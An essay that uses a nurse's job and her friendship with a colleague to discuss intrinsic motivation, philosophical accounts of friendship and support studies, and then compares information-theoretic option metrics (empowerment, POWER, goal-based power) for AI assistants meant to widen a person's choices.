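*A structural model of intrinsic motivation* (Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues, 2018) proposes that the connection between an activity and its goal explains intrinsic motivation in general. On this account, called means–ends fusion, a person is intrinsically motivated to the extent that she experiences the activity and its goal as one thing. A more recent paper, *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time Culture and Goal Domains*, describes this in terms of the separation, in the mind or in time, between pursuing a goal and getting its benefits. Fusion is high for someone strolling in a park, who would find it strange to be asked what the stroll was for, and lower for someone crossing the same park on the way to work, who could answer at once.

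Kruglanski and colleagues list four things that bring an activity and its goal together:

- **Repetition:** the activity has led to the goal many times.
- **Uniqueness:** the activity serves only that goal, and nothing else serves it as well.
- **Similarity:** the activity resembles the goal, as taking a course resembles improving oneself more than it resembles relaxing.
- **Timing:** the goal arrives during the activity or very soon afterwards.

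Uniqueness is one explanation of the undermining effect. When an activity is linked to only one goal, the link is strong, and each further goal weakens it. In a study that Fishbach and Woolley describe, children aged three to five ate less of a snack after hearing that it would help them learn to read or count. The children had been eating it for the taste, and the extra benefit weakened the link between the snack and that goal. Fishbach and Woolley explain the West Point results similarly, but they add that an activity with too few goals may not seem worth the effort.

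If timing matters, an immediate reward should make people enjoy an activity more than a delayed one. In one experiment, Woolley and Fishbach paid people to read an excerpt from a book. Some expected the money immediately and others expected it a month later. Those who expected it immediately found the excerpt more interesting and were more likely to choose to keep reading in their free time. This conflicts with the undermining effect less than it may seem to, because all the readers had agreed to a paid task from the start and only the payment date differed.

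Fishbach and Woolley argue that fusion depends on how a person connects an activity with its goal, not on what the goal is. Deci and Ryan's self-determination theory gives the goal a larger role. It holds that people have basic needs for autonomy, competence and connection with others, and that activities serving those needs are the most likely to be intrinsically motivated. Fishbach and Woolley counter with the example of an employee who sits through a long, difficult training programme to qualify for promotion. His goal is growth, but he doesn't experience the training as an end. A colleague absorbed in chasing a bonus may experience her work as an end, although her goal is money. These examples show that the type of goal doesn't determine whether fusion occurs, but it could still make fusion more or less likely, and Fishbach and Woolley accept that it often does.

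They also say that gambling becomes intrinsically motivating because the hope of winning fuses with pulling the lever, and that opioid addiction develops when a patient can no longer separate taking the drug from feeling well. In both cases a person treats something bad for them as an end. So fusion belongs with Korsgaard's first distinction, and it can't show that a thing is worth valuing. Fusion also differs from her conditional ends. A dressing that stops pain at once should feel more like its own reward to Ana than one that prevents an infection three weeks later, even if both do equal good and she would give up either if it did no good.

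Enjoyment can also increase what an activity achieves. Woolley and Fishbach assigned some online workers to rate photographs of cute animals for 30 cents a minute, and others to count letters in words for 40 cents a minute. Those rating photographs kept going long enough to earn more overall. When other workers could choose between the tasks, about half chose to count letters. In a separate study, people who enjoyed working on their New Year's resolutions were more likely to be keeping them two months later, but people who thought their resolutions were more important were not clearly more likely to be keeping them. A job's worth as a means therefore depends partly on its worth as an end, at least when people can stop whenever they like. Ana can't leave in the middle of a shift, so for her the effect would appear over years, in whether she remains a nurse.

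Adding up the two values becomes harder when they fuse. Suppose that reading the excerpt is worth 2 to someone and the payment is worth 5, and that immediate payment makes the reading itself feel worth 4. The total seems to have risen from 7 to 9, but if the extra 2 is only excitement about the money, some of the payment's value may have been counted twice. If the reader has become more interested in the book, the 2 is a real addition and should outlast the payment. Some readers chose to continue in their free time, which suggests that at least some of the increase was interest. An experimenter can separate the amounts by changing when the payment is made and watching what people do afterwards. The reader may not be able to separate them by thinking about it, because the pleasure of reading and the pleasure of being paid feel like one pleasure.

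## Friendship: support that depends on caring for the friend

Friendship seems to be an unusual means, because it works properly only for people who don't treat it merely as a means. This makes Ana's friendship the reverse of her nursing, which is worth doing for its own sake only while it is useful.

### Aristotle's three kinds of friendship

In Book VIII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that friends wish each other well for the other's sake, and that each knows the other does. Nobody can be friends with wine, because they only want it to keep until they drink it. He thinks people love what is useful, pleasant or good, so he distinguishes three kinds of friendship. Friends of use value the advantages they get from each other. Friends of pleasure enjoy each other's company, as people do with a witty companion. Friends of character love each other for who they are.

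The first two kinds end easily, because the friends lose their reason for the friendship once the advantage or the fun runs out. Friendships of character last as long as the friends remain good. They are rare, partly because good people are rare and partly because friends need time to learn to trust each other.

Aristotle adds that friends of character are also useful and pleasant to each other, so the best kind of friendship is a mixed goal. He thinks a good person is useful to a friend because of the same character that the friend loves. In the lesser friendships, by contrast, only chance connects usefulness and pleasure, so they rarely occur together.

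The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friendship* finds a tension in this scheme. If one person wishes another well only because of the benefits, it is hard to see how the wish can be for the other's sake. Aristotle partly concedes this, since he says that friends of use love profit rather than each other, and that people call them friends because they resemble real friends. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *On Friendship*, a review of a book by the philosopher Alexander Nehamas, reports that he denies such relationships are friendships in the modern sense at all. He also thinks that a good friendship is a close one, whether or not the friends are virtuous. He seems right that virtue isn't required, since Ana and Bea don't have to be especially good people to care about each other.

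Aristotle says that friends of use complain constantly, because each wants the better of the bargain. Some of them agree on terms, as traders do. Others give help as if to a friend but expect at least as much back, and feel cheated if it doesn't come. He suggests that friends of use should measure a favour by how much it benefits the recipient, while friends of character should measure it by something closer to what the giver intended. If Bea agrees to cover a shift that the hospital then cancels, a friend of use would owe her nothing, but Ana would still be grateful.

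### Why the support depends on the caring

The claim that friendship gives its full support only to people who care about the friend is an old one. It can be set out in six steps:

1. People often need the most help when they are least able to return it, for example during a long illness.
2. Someone who values a friend only for her support has no reason to help her once helping costs more than it is likely to bring back.
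3. Close friends usually find out how they are valued, and most people stop doing costly favours for someone who wouldn't do the same for them.
4. So a person who values a friend only for her support will probably lose it when she needs it most.
5. Some of the good of friendship, such as the pleasure of being close to someone, exists only where the friends care about each other.
6. So a friendship gives its full support only to someone who values the friend for more than the support.

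Suppose in an ordinary year Ana needs six shifts covered and covers six in return. Any colleague willing to swap would do as well as Bea. Then Ana's mother falls ill, and Ana needs 20 shifts covered and can't cover any. A colleague who was only swapping might do two or three before asking when she would get them back. Bea would probably do many more, and those extra shifts matter most to Ana.

The third step generalizes about people and has exceptions. A skilled pretender might enjoy years of help from a friend who never found out. But she would miss some of what friendship offers, according to an argument the philosopher Michael Stocker published in 1976 (which appeared in French in 2008 in *La schizophrénie des théories éthiques contemporaines*). Stocker considers egoists who do everything for their own pleasure. They have good reason to want love and friendship, which are among the greatest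 sources of pleasure. They can have absorbing conversations and good meals with other people. But loving someone involves acting for that person's sake, so an egoist can't get the pleasures of love while she acts only for her own pleasure.

A pretender can get Bea to cover her shifts, at least for a while, because Bea really cares about her. So the fourth step of the argument holds only for pretenders who can't keep up the pretense. The fifth step holds even for those who are never found out, because someone who doesn't care about Bea can't get the pleasure of caring about her.

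The conclusion also includes the words "more than the support", so Ana can value the support too. She can be glad that Bea is reliable, and even count on it, without harming the friendship.

### The hospital visitor

In Stocker's best-known example, a patient recovering from a long illness is bored and lonely, and Smith comes across town to visit. The patient thanks him warmly, and Smith answers that he was only doing his duty. At first the patient takes this for modesty, but Smith means it literally. He came because he thought he ought to, and he would have visited anyone else who needed cheering up as much.

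The patient still has the company, and Smith is neither selfish nor insincere, so it is not obvious what is missing. *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (Railton, 1984) gives an example that suggests it is something other than affection. John feels great affection for his wife, Anne, and looks after her very well. When a friend praises him for it, he explains that people should help each other when they are in an especially good position to do so, and that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone. He adds that, because of his affection, it is no great burden. Anne might well be hurt to hear this. She would have hoped that "It's Anne" was a reason in itself, but for John it counts only as part of a more general reason about doing good.

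Smith likewise has a reason to visit someone in the patient's position, but no reason that is about this patient in particular. Stocker similarly says that egoists treat other people as essentially replaceable, because anything with the same effects would do. He says it is intolerable to believe that someone we love sees us that way.

The patient presumably wanted a friend to visit, and not just the feeling that one had, so Smith's explanation was not the only source of harm. If Smith had kept quiet, the patient would have felt as cheerful as after a friend's visit, but he would have been mistaken about something that mattered to him. Railton makes a related point with Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that can give people any experiences they like. Most people recoil from the idea of living in it, because they care about what they actually do and are as well as how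 life seems to them.

Duty can still have a place in friendship. Railton points out that when friends are exasperated with each other, it is better to do what friendship would have prompted than to do nothing. Strong affection can also lead people astray, as when a husband is grossly overprotective. If Bea is worn out one Friday and covers a shift only because she promised Ana, she is still Ana's friend. Smith differs from Bea because he only ever comes out of duty.

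### Caring directly, on a condition

An egoist could try to escape Stocker's argument by learning to care about other people and forgetting that her aim was her own pleasure. Stocker accepts that this may be possible, but he wonders how she would know whether it was still working. She might need a mental alarm clock to wake her from her unselfishness now and then so that she could check. He thinks she would lead a divided life, with motives that differed from the reasons that justified them.

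Railton replies that she doesn't have to hide anything from herself. He describes a tennis player so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. A coach tells him to think more about the game itself, and he gradually becomes devoted to it. He plays better and enjoys it more. He knows he would have given up the experiment if his game hadn't improved, but he now plays largely for the sake of playing.

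Railton thinks friendship can work the same way. Someone who wants to be happy may notice that the happiest people are loyal to their friends. He then has to become loyal, not just seem it, because those people are happy through being loyal. Once he is loyal, he does things for his friends' sake, without thinking about what he gets out of it. But he still meets what Railton calls a counterfactual condition, which is that he wouldn't live like this if it were incompatible with the happiest life open to him.

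The condition can also be moral. Juan, the other husband in Railton's paper, says that he looks after his wife, Linda, because he loves her. When a friend presses him about all the needier people he could be helping, Juan answers that the world is better when people can have relationships like his, and that nobody could have one if everyone kept asking who was most in need. He would look for a different way of life if he thought his own was morally indefensible. But when he does something for Linda, he is usually thinking about her, not about the state of the world.

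Railton argues that Juan can value Linda as an end even though his commitment has a condition attached, because valuing something as an end depends on what gives a person reasons, not on how strong those reasons are. If an end had to outweigh everything else, nobody could be committed to both a spouse and a child, since at most one could come first when their interests conflicted. "Contingency is not expendability," he writes. The removal test doesn't distinguish the two, so it would wrongly count Juan's marriage as a means, as it did Ana's nursing.

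Railton accepts that it matters what the condition is. Bea would hardly mind learning that Ana would end the friendship if Bea became cruel, but she might mind very much if Ana would end it as soon as Ana could be slightly happier without it. Railton leaves open whether people with such a selfish condition could have the happiest sort of relationships. He also says that the happiest people may be those who would knowingly give up some happiness for other things they value. If so, someone who wanted to be as happy as possible would have a reason to stop making happiness their overall aim.

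### Whether the friend is still replaceable

Railton was defending consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best results overall. In *Why It Is Wrong to Be Always Guided by the Best*, Kapur (1991) argues that his defence fails. (Most of the later debate calls her Neera Badhwar, a name she has also published under.) She accepts for the sake of argument that a person could feel and act as Juan does, but she objects that Juan's two commitments contradict each other.

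Kapur distinguishes means friendships, which people value chiefly for their usefulness, from end friendships, in which each friend loves the other for her character and her own way of seeing things. An end friend is irreplaceable because nobody else has exactly that character and outlook. A consistent consequentialist would have to tell her friend that she values her for herself, but only as long as doing so promotes the overall good. Kapur thinks this leaves only an instrumental commitment, because anything that did more good could take the friend's place.

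Her example is a society with two hostile religious camps, in which a friendship between members of different camps is causing violence. If ending the friendship would do the most good, a consequentialist has to end it. The consequentialist may be sad about that, but can't think the friendship still mattered morally beyond what it contributed to the total good.

Kapur too quickly infers "because" from "only as long as". Ana will stay in her flat only as long as the roof is sound, but the roof isn't why she lives there. Similarly, a condition on continuing a friendship doesn't have to be the reason for having it. This is Railton's point about reasons and their strength, and it seems to answer the charge of contradiction.

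But a sound roof is a minimum standard, whereas consequentialists have to do the most good they can. Suppose that Ana's friendship with Bea does 10 units of good, and that Ana could do 11 by giving the same evenings to a lonelier colleague. If her condition for keeping the friendship is that it does at least 5, she stays with Bea. If her condition is that nothing else would do more good, she should switch to the colleague, and switch again if she could do 12 elsewhere. The second condition makes Bea replaceable in a way that the first does not, and Kapur's objection is much more convincing against it.

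Railton has a partial answer to this too. People who were always ready to switch couldn't form close friendships, and the world would be worse without those. So consequentialists have reason to develop commitments strong enough that they would sometimes stand by a friend even when they knew they could do slightly more good elsewhere. Leaving Bea for the extra unit might be the right act by their own standard, but they still shouldn't be the sort of people who are inclined to do it. *When Will Your Consequentialist Friend Abandon You for the Greater Good?* describes this reply, which stresses the value of friendship and separates the standard of right action from the way people make decisions, as the most prominent response to the objection.

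Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, answer that the trouble lies in the conditions that govern the relationship, not in what the person is thinking at the time. They think these conditions help to make it the kind of relationship it is. A therapist, for example, may be very fond of a patient, but their relationship is professional because she will end it when the treatment is finished. *Consequentialist Friendship and Quasi-instrumental Goods* (2002) similarly argues that consequentialists who love their friends must still act as if the friends were merely useful.

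Shared history is another possible explanation for why friends are irreplaceable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jennifer Whiting's suggestion that people's reasons for starting a friendship could apply to many others, but their reasons for continuing it come from their history of concern for each other. The lonelier colleague has no such history with Ana. The entry expresses doubt that this is enough. If a friend loses all the qualities that made her worth befriending, it is unclear why the past should justify staying. Perhaps it justifies staying for a while and trying to help, which is more than anyone owes a stranger with the same faults.

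Kapur accepts that it can be right to sacrifice a friendship, but she rejects any theory in which the friendship has no moral weight of its own. That dispute is about what makes actions right, and Ana doesn't have to settle it to know how she values Bea. It is enough that she acts for Bea's sake and wouldn't trade her for a slightly better friend.

### Experiments on repayment and help

Psychologists can test the third step of the argument, that people notice how others value them and respond to it. Margaret Clark and Judson Mills published two relevant experiments in 1979. In the first, male students helped an attractive woman with a task, and she thanked them. She also returned the favour to some of them straight away. Some of the men had heard that she was single and wanted to meet people, and others that she was married. The men who could hope for a closer relationship liked her less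 if she repaid them, while the others liked her more. In the second experiment, women who expected to become friendly with another student liked her less if she helped them and then asked for a favour.

Clark and Mills distinguished communal relationships, in which people give help because someone needs it, from exchange relationships, in which they give it in return for help. Aristotle made much the same distinction when he called immediate payment purely commercial. The results support the third step, since people responded to signs of how someone else saw the relationship. But the participants were strangers in a laboratory, and the experiments measured liking rather than how much help anyone gave later. The single woman's prompt repayment may also have seemed like a polite way of saying that she wasn't interested.

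Niall Bolger, Adam Zuckerman and Ronald Kessler (2000) studied couples while one partner was preparing for the New York bar exam. In daily diaries, examinees recorded the support they received and their partners recorded the support they gave, so the researchers could identify support that the examinee hadn't noticed. Examinees tended to feel more depressed when they reported receiving support, and less depressed when their partners had given support that they didn't report.

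One explanation is that noticing help makes people feel indebted or incapable. Another is that partners help more openly on bad days. Experiments can rule out the second explanation, and Bolger and David Amarel later ran several with women who expected to give a speech. A woman working with the researchers posed as another participant, and her advice calmed the women more when she gave it indirectly than when she offered it openly as help.

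This seems at first to be a problem for Stocker's view. His patient needs to know that a friend came, and why, whereas the examinees did best when they didn't know that anyone had helped. Some of the benefit of support evidently doesn't depend on recognizing that somebody cares. If a partner quietly does the washing-up, the examinee gets an extra hour to study, whatever the partner's motive.

A diary study of 67 couples by Natalya Maisel and Shelly Gable (2009) makes the conflict look smaller. They found that support, noticed or not, helped only when it was responsive, meaning that it suited what the recipient needed. Responsive support usually requires paying attention, and people pay most attention to those they care about. This plausibly links caring to useful support, but the study didn't test the link by comparing partners who cared for each other with partners who only wanted something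 from each other.

None of these experiments tests the whole argument. To do that, researchers would have to find out why people valued their friends, then follow those people through a long illness or other hardship to see who still had help at the end.

### If someone else covered the shifts

Suppose that a new colleague, Dan, offers to cover Ana's shifts whenever she needs it. He is as good a nurse as Bea, never refuses and wants nothing in return. In an ordinary week Ana would lose very little by accepting, because she would still get the evening off she wanted. Dan could easily replace Bea for the purpose of covering shifts, and so could software that filled the rota.

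Ana might lose more in the year of her mother's illness. Bea would notice that Ana was exhausted and offer to take a shift before Ana thought of asking. Dan could learn to do that, but by then he would be paying close attention to how Ana was, and might be becoming a friend himself. Ana might also miss knowing that it was Bea who had got up at five for her. Suppose a covered shift is worth 6 to Ana whoever does it, and another 1 if Bea does it. If Dan covers the shift instead of Bea, Ana loses only the 1.

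Ana would still have Bea. Aristotle observes that people in need want benefits from their friends, but even people who have everything want to spend their days with their friends. Ana and Bea would still have supper together, and the suppers might be more relaxed if neither was tired from the other's shifts.

In the reverse test, Dan takes Bea's place at supper, while Bea goes on covering the shifts as a colleague. Dan may be just as funny and kind, but Ana would have lost the person she has been talking to for years, and reliable cover wouldn't make up for that. Railton notes that friends are part of what a friendship is, rather than a means of achieving it. Ana can replace the help and keep the friend, but if she lost the friend she would probably lose the extra help too, because nobody else would have Bea's reasons for giving it.

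Bea might mind Dan's offer more than Ana does. Aristotle thought that friendship lies more in loving than in being loved, and covering the shifts was one way Bea looked after her friend.

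## What an option metric measures

An assistant that maximized Ana's options might recruit Dan to cover her shifts without any information about how she or Bea would feel. It would need only an option metric. Researchers have proposed several, which differ in whether they count the states a person could reach, the effects of what she actually does, the rewards she could collect or the goals she could attain.

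To compare them, suppose Ana has a free evening each week and can use it in four ways. She would enjoy a history course, which leads to eight outcomes, such as teaching at a local school or giving tours at the museum. She would hate a bookkeeping course, which also leads to eight. She would enjoy a pottery course, which leads to four. Or she could stay at home and pick from four outcomes that need no course, such as extra shifts.

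Each course takes two steps, one to finish the classes and one to move into an outcome, while staying at home takes one step. Ana can't delay or drop out. She is sure to get whichever outcome she picks, it lasts, and no outcome is on more than one list.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted a score that would suit any animal or robot without being redesigned for each task. They noticed that sugar opens up more possibilities for a bacterium, as status does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person. Players of the board game Othello had similarly learned to value mobility, the number of moves open to them.

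Counting moves isn't enough, because two moves can have the same effect and one move can have several. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treated actions as messages and the later state of the world as what the receiver gets. Mutual information is the average amount, in bits, that someone could learn about the action by looking at that state:

*MI(A; S) = Σ p(a) × p(s | a) × log₂ [p(s | a) / p(s)]*

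*A* is the person's action and *S* is the later state, with *a* and *s* as possible values of each. The person takes action *a* with probability *p(a)*, the action leads to *s* with probability *p(s | a)*, and the overall probability of *s* is *p(s)*. Σ means the sum over every pair of action and state.

For example, Ana might press a light switch up half the time and down the other half. If the switch works, each action always produces its own result, and each result occurs half the time. Each action adds ½ × log₂ 2 to the sum, for a total of 1 bit. If the switch is dead, *p(s | a)* equals *p(s)*, so the logarithm and the score are both zero. If a loose wire gives the wrong result one time in four, the score is about 0.19 bits.

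Mutual information depends on how often the person takes each action. Empowerment is the highest value that any pattern of actions could give:

*empowerment = max over p(a) of MI(A; S)*

*A* now stands for a sequence of *n* actions, and *S* for the state after the last of them. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) uses a case in which many actions are equivalent to explain why a maximum is needed. If 99 of the 100 buttons on a panel do the same thing, someone who presses them at random nearly always gets the same result, and the mutual information is about 0.08 bits. Someone who knows the panel can choose either of the two results, so the maximum is 1 bit.

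When each action has exactly one result, empowerment depends only on how many states the person can reach. Mutual information is the uncertainty about the later state minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known, and here none remains. The uncertainty about the later state is greatest when every reachable state is equally likely, and it then equals the logarithm of their number. *Empowerment – an Introduction* (2013) shows that empowerment in such a world is log₂ *N* bits, where *N* is the number of reachable states, so each doubling of *N* adds one bit.

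Measured two steps ahead, history and bookkeeping therefore each score log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and pottery and staying at home each score log₂ 4 = 2. The scores depend on the number of steps. Measured only one step ahead, all three courses would score log₂ 1 = 0, because Ana would be at the end of her classes whatever she did, while staying at home would still score 2. Before she chooses anything, all 24 outcomes are open to her, which gives a score of about 4.58 bits if measured far enough ahead. Every choice lowers that score, history by about 1.58 bits and staying at home by about 2.58.

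An option metric also depends on what counts as a different state. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The two actions have the same result if the state records only which page is showing, but different results if it also records what the reader feels and sees while turning the page. In their own version, the state is whatever the agent's sensors register, useful or not. They imagine an animal that lives in total darkness and can produce a flash that it sees. The flash raises the animal's empowerment whether or not it helps the animal.

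### What the person actually does

Empowerment includes outcomes that a person would never choose. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses effective empowerment instead, which is computed from the person's actual behaviour:

*effective empowerment = average of Σ γᵗ × MI(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)*

At time *t*, the world is in state *sₜ* and the person takes action *aₜ*. The later state *s⁺* is a random number of steps ahead. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the average number of steps, which is about ten when γ is 0.9. The sum adds up the scores at successive times, with less weight on later ones. An assistant that maximizes it has a reason to steer the person towards situations where her actions will matter. The average is over the ways events could unfold.

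This formula has no maximum over patterns of behaviour, so it is much easier to estimate, because the assistant can learn from what people do without having to work out what they could have done. The paper also proves, under strong assumptions, a link between this score and the reward a person can expect.

Suppose Ana has finished the history course and is about to pick one of its eight outcomes. Ignoring discounting, if she is equally likely to pick any of them, her effective empowerment is 3 bits, the same as her empowerment. If she picks teaching half the time and spreads the rest evenly over the other seven, her effective empowerment is about 2.4 bits. If she is certain to teach, it is zero, because an observer learns nothing from her action.

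It seems odd to give the lowest score to someone who knows exactly what she wants. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) similarly point out that maximizing a closely related quantity requires random behaviour, whereas a person pursuing a goal tends to avoid randomness. The problem is smaller if the probabilities cover many people with different goals, or one person whose goals vary, because the actions then vary even if each goal leads to predictable actions.

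Maximizing one score can also lead to different behaviour from maximizing the other. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hiker on a mountain who can either climb to the peak and stay there, with every trail still available, or set off down one of the trails. An agent that seeks states with high empowerment goes to the peak. An agent that maximizes effective empowerment from the peak learns a set of different routes down. Ji and colleagues describe the first as being in control and the second as actively exerting control.

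*AvE* (2020), the first paper to test an assistant of this kind with real users, used a rougher measure, the spread of a person's possible end states, because calculating empowerment was too slow. For a simple grid, though, it could count the states directly. In one test, four heavy blocks trapped a simulated person in the middle of the grid. An assistant that moved blocks to increase empowerment, without knowing the goal, always freed the person to reach it, in 4.8 steps on average. One that tried to guess the goal from among all the squares failed half the time, sometimes because it put a block on the goal. Given only two possible goals, one of them correct, the guessing assistant always succeeded and was faster, averaging 2.57 steps.

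### Averaging over rewards

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, were interested in whether AI systems would seek power for themselves. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and represent each goal by a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state. Their metric, POWER, asks how well an agent could do on average if someone picked the reward function at random:

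*POWER(s) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × average over R of [V(s) − R(s)]*

*R* is a reward function, and *R(s)* is the reward of the present state, *s*. *V(s)* is the largest total reward the agent could collect from *s* onwards, including *R(s)*, with each later step counting γ times as much as the one before. Turner and colleagues subtract *R(s)* because the agent cannot control which state it is already in. The fraction in front keeps the score from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

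Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9. In a dead end, the agent collects ½ per step on average forever, for a discounted total of 5. Subtracting the present reward of ½ leaves 4.5, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives a POWER of 0.5. If the agent can either stay put forever or move once and stay there, it can take the better of two rewards, which is ⅔ on average, so POWER is ⅔.

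The best of *k* such numbers averages *k*/(*k* + 1). Staying at home leads to four outcomes, so it gives Ana a POWER of ⅘, or 0.80. With a course, the end of the classes takes up one step and counts for a tenth of the score, at an average reward of ½. The outcome counts for the other nine tenths. History and bookkeeping each score 0.1 × ½ + 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.85, and pottery scores 0.1 × ½ + 0.9 × ⅘ = 0.77. Pottery also leads to four outcomes, but it now scores less than staying at home because its outcomes arrive later.

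Turner and colleagues point out that POWER depends on which reward functions go into the average. If the only possible reward is for being in the dead end, the dead end gets the highest score. Someone could use this to score bookkeeping lower than history, but only by putting information about Ana's tastes into the average, and an option-maximizing assistant is supposed to work without that information.

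### Counting goals

The definition of empowerment does not refer to goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use two versions of an assistant to show how badly this can go wrong. In the first, a person can flip any of seven switches unrelated to her four possible goals, but the assistant blocks every route to those goals. In the second, the switches are frozen and she can reach any of the four goals.

With three steps to act in, the first version scores 9 bits (3 × log₂ 8), because at each step she can flip one of the seven switches or do nothing. The second scores only about 3.7 bits (log₂ 13), because she can move to one of four goals at one of three times, or never move, which gives 13 distinguishable histories. An assistant that maximized empowerment would choose the version with the switches.

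A goal-based metric avoids this by counting only goals. An early form, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), measured roughly how many goals a person could freely choose to reach, given what she knows and how well she can plan. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a newer form from explicit axioms. They treat a goal *g* as a set of states, namely those in which the person has what she wanted. Their metric has two parts. The first, *C(s, g)*, is how capable the person is of attaining goal *g* from state *s*:

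- If *s* is one of the states in *g*, then *C(s, g)* = 1.
- If *s* is a final state outside *g*, then *C(s, g)* = 0.
- Otherwise, *C(s, g)* = γ × the average of *C(s′, g)* over the possible next states *s′*.

*C* is the chance of attaining the goal, discounted by a factor of γ for each step it takes. To compute the average, the assistant needs a model of how the person would act if she had each possible goal *g*, but it doesn't need to know which goal she actually has.

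The second part combines these capabilities into the person's power, *I(s)*:

*I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ*

The sum covers every goal on the list, and the exponent ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1. Someone who can attain any one of *k* goals immediately and with certainty has a power of log₂ *k* bits, which matches empowerment in a predictable world. In the example with the switches, with no discount for delay, the second assistant gives the person log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The first leaves her with a capability of zero for every goal, so her power is minus infinity.

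Heitzig and Potham's first axiom for *I*, neutrality, requires power to depend only on how many goals the person can attain to each degree, not on which goals they are. If teaching history became as hard for Ana to attain as a bookkeeping job is now, and the bookkeeping job became as easy as teaching is now, her power would stay the same. Under another axiom, adding an unreachable goal to the list doesn't change her power.

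A third is that transferring capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power, which requires ζ > 1. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2, partly for symmetry. With that value and no delay, a choice between two outcomes the person can bring about with certainty is worth 1 bit. Two outcomes that each happen half the time whatever the person does are worth log₂ (¼ + ¼) = −1 bit.

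Even a neutral metric depends on some judgement about goals, because somebody has to write the list. If the list names five schools instead of having "teach history" as one goal, that goal may count five times rather than once. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list can distort the score this way and offer an alternative that makes every possible state a goal.

The model of behaviour also matters. If someone wired Ana's light switch the wrong way round, it would still give her 1 bit of empowerment, because each position would still have its own result. But if she is modelled as pressing up when she wants light, her capability of getting light would be zero. Heitzig and Potham show that if the model also makes people more likely to choose wrongly as a menu grows, their power is greatest at a certain length, which might be 19 items for a person of a given accuracy. Empowerment in a predictable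 world would keep rising with every item added.

Each of these scores is for one person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* simulated assistants that increased one user's effective empowerment, and found that they reduced a bystander's in 27% to 96% of the environments, depending on the conditions. Heitzig and Potham combine people's scores in a way that protects those with the least power. At one setting of their formula, taking one person from 1 bit to zero would outweigh any gain to three others who started with 1 bit each. An assistant with that setting would be unlikely to take away Bea's last free evening to give Ana more.

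### The four choices compared

We can apply goal-based power to Ana's evening with γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2, counting only the final outcomes as goals. Heitzig and Potham count goals this way when they compare their metric with empowerment, although it sets aside their requirement that every state, including the present one, belong to some goal.

Each of the history course's eight outcomes is two steps away, so *C* = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and *C*² = 0.6561. The course's score is log₂ (8 × 0.6561) = log₂ 5.2488, or about 2.39 bits. Bookkeeping has the same calculation and score. Pottery has four outcomes, also two steps away, so its score is log₂ (4 × 0.6561) = log₂ 2.6244, or about 1.39 bits. Staying at home has four outcomes one step away, so *C* = 0.9, *C*² = 0.81, and the score is log₂ (4 × 0.81) = log₂ 3.24, or about 1.70 bits.

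| | Outcomes | Steps | Empowerment (bits) | POWER | Goal-based power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **History (enjoyed)** | 8 | 2 | 3 | 0.85 | 2.39 |
| **Bookkeeping (hated)** | 8 | 2 | 3 | 0.85 | 2.39 |
| **Pottery (enjoyed)** | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.77 | 1.39 |
| **Staying at home** | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.80 | 1.70 |

Effective empowerment isn't in the table because it depends on how Ana would choose among the outcomes. Each of the other metrics gives history and bookkeeping the same score because it doesn't take into account which one she likes.

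In the last column, each step of delay lowers the score by about 0.30 bits, and doubling the number of outcomes raises it by 1 bit. History therefore scores higher than staying at home even though it takes longer, but it would score lower if it took five steps.

The order of the last two rows is less secure because it depends on which states count as goals. If every state counted, including the present one and the end of the classes, pottery would score about 2.15 bits and staying at home about 2.08. Pottery would score higher, even though Ana's situation hadn't changed, because finishing the classes would be one more goal she could attain.

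Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared the metrics more broadly in 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. They ranked the states in each environment by empowerment and by a quantity that rises with goal-based power. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Agreement was also easier than usual in these environments, because every outcome was somebody's possible goal and there were no useless switches. The choice of metric therefore matters even when no metric is obviously failing.

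### An assistant that stops at the next decision

The coding assistant that Ellis and colleagues described in October 2025 doesn't calculate any of these scores in full. It relies on the simpler idea that a programmer typing something entirely predictable isn't influencing the program much.

To train it, Ellis and colleagues took programs written for 4,138 competition problems and cut each one off at a random point. A language model that could see only the code up to the cut then estimated how probable the rest was, piece by piece. They kept the longest continuation that satisfied this rule:

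*−log₂ (probability of the whole continuation) < η*

The threshold η (eta) sets how much surprise the rule allows. They then trained the assistant to produce exactly that continuation and stop.

Suppose the model gives the next four pieces of code probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. Multiplying them in turn gives combined probabilities of 0.95, 0.855, about 0.77 and about 0.23. In the simulations, η was 0.32, which requires a combined probability above about 0.80, so the assistant would learn to write two pieces and stop. In the study with people, η was 4, which requires only 0.0625, so the assistant would write all four pieces and continue until the combined probability fell below that threshold.

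An action can't carry more information about the future than there is uncertainty about the action, so predictable code must have low effective empowerment. Unpredictable code can have low effective empowerment too, because a choice that is hard to predict may not matter. For example, it can be hard to guess whether a programmer will name a variable "total" or "sum", but the name makes no difference to what the program does. The rule could make the assistant stop there too, although the programmer might have been happy for it to choose.

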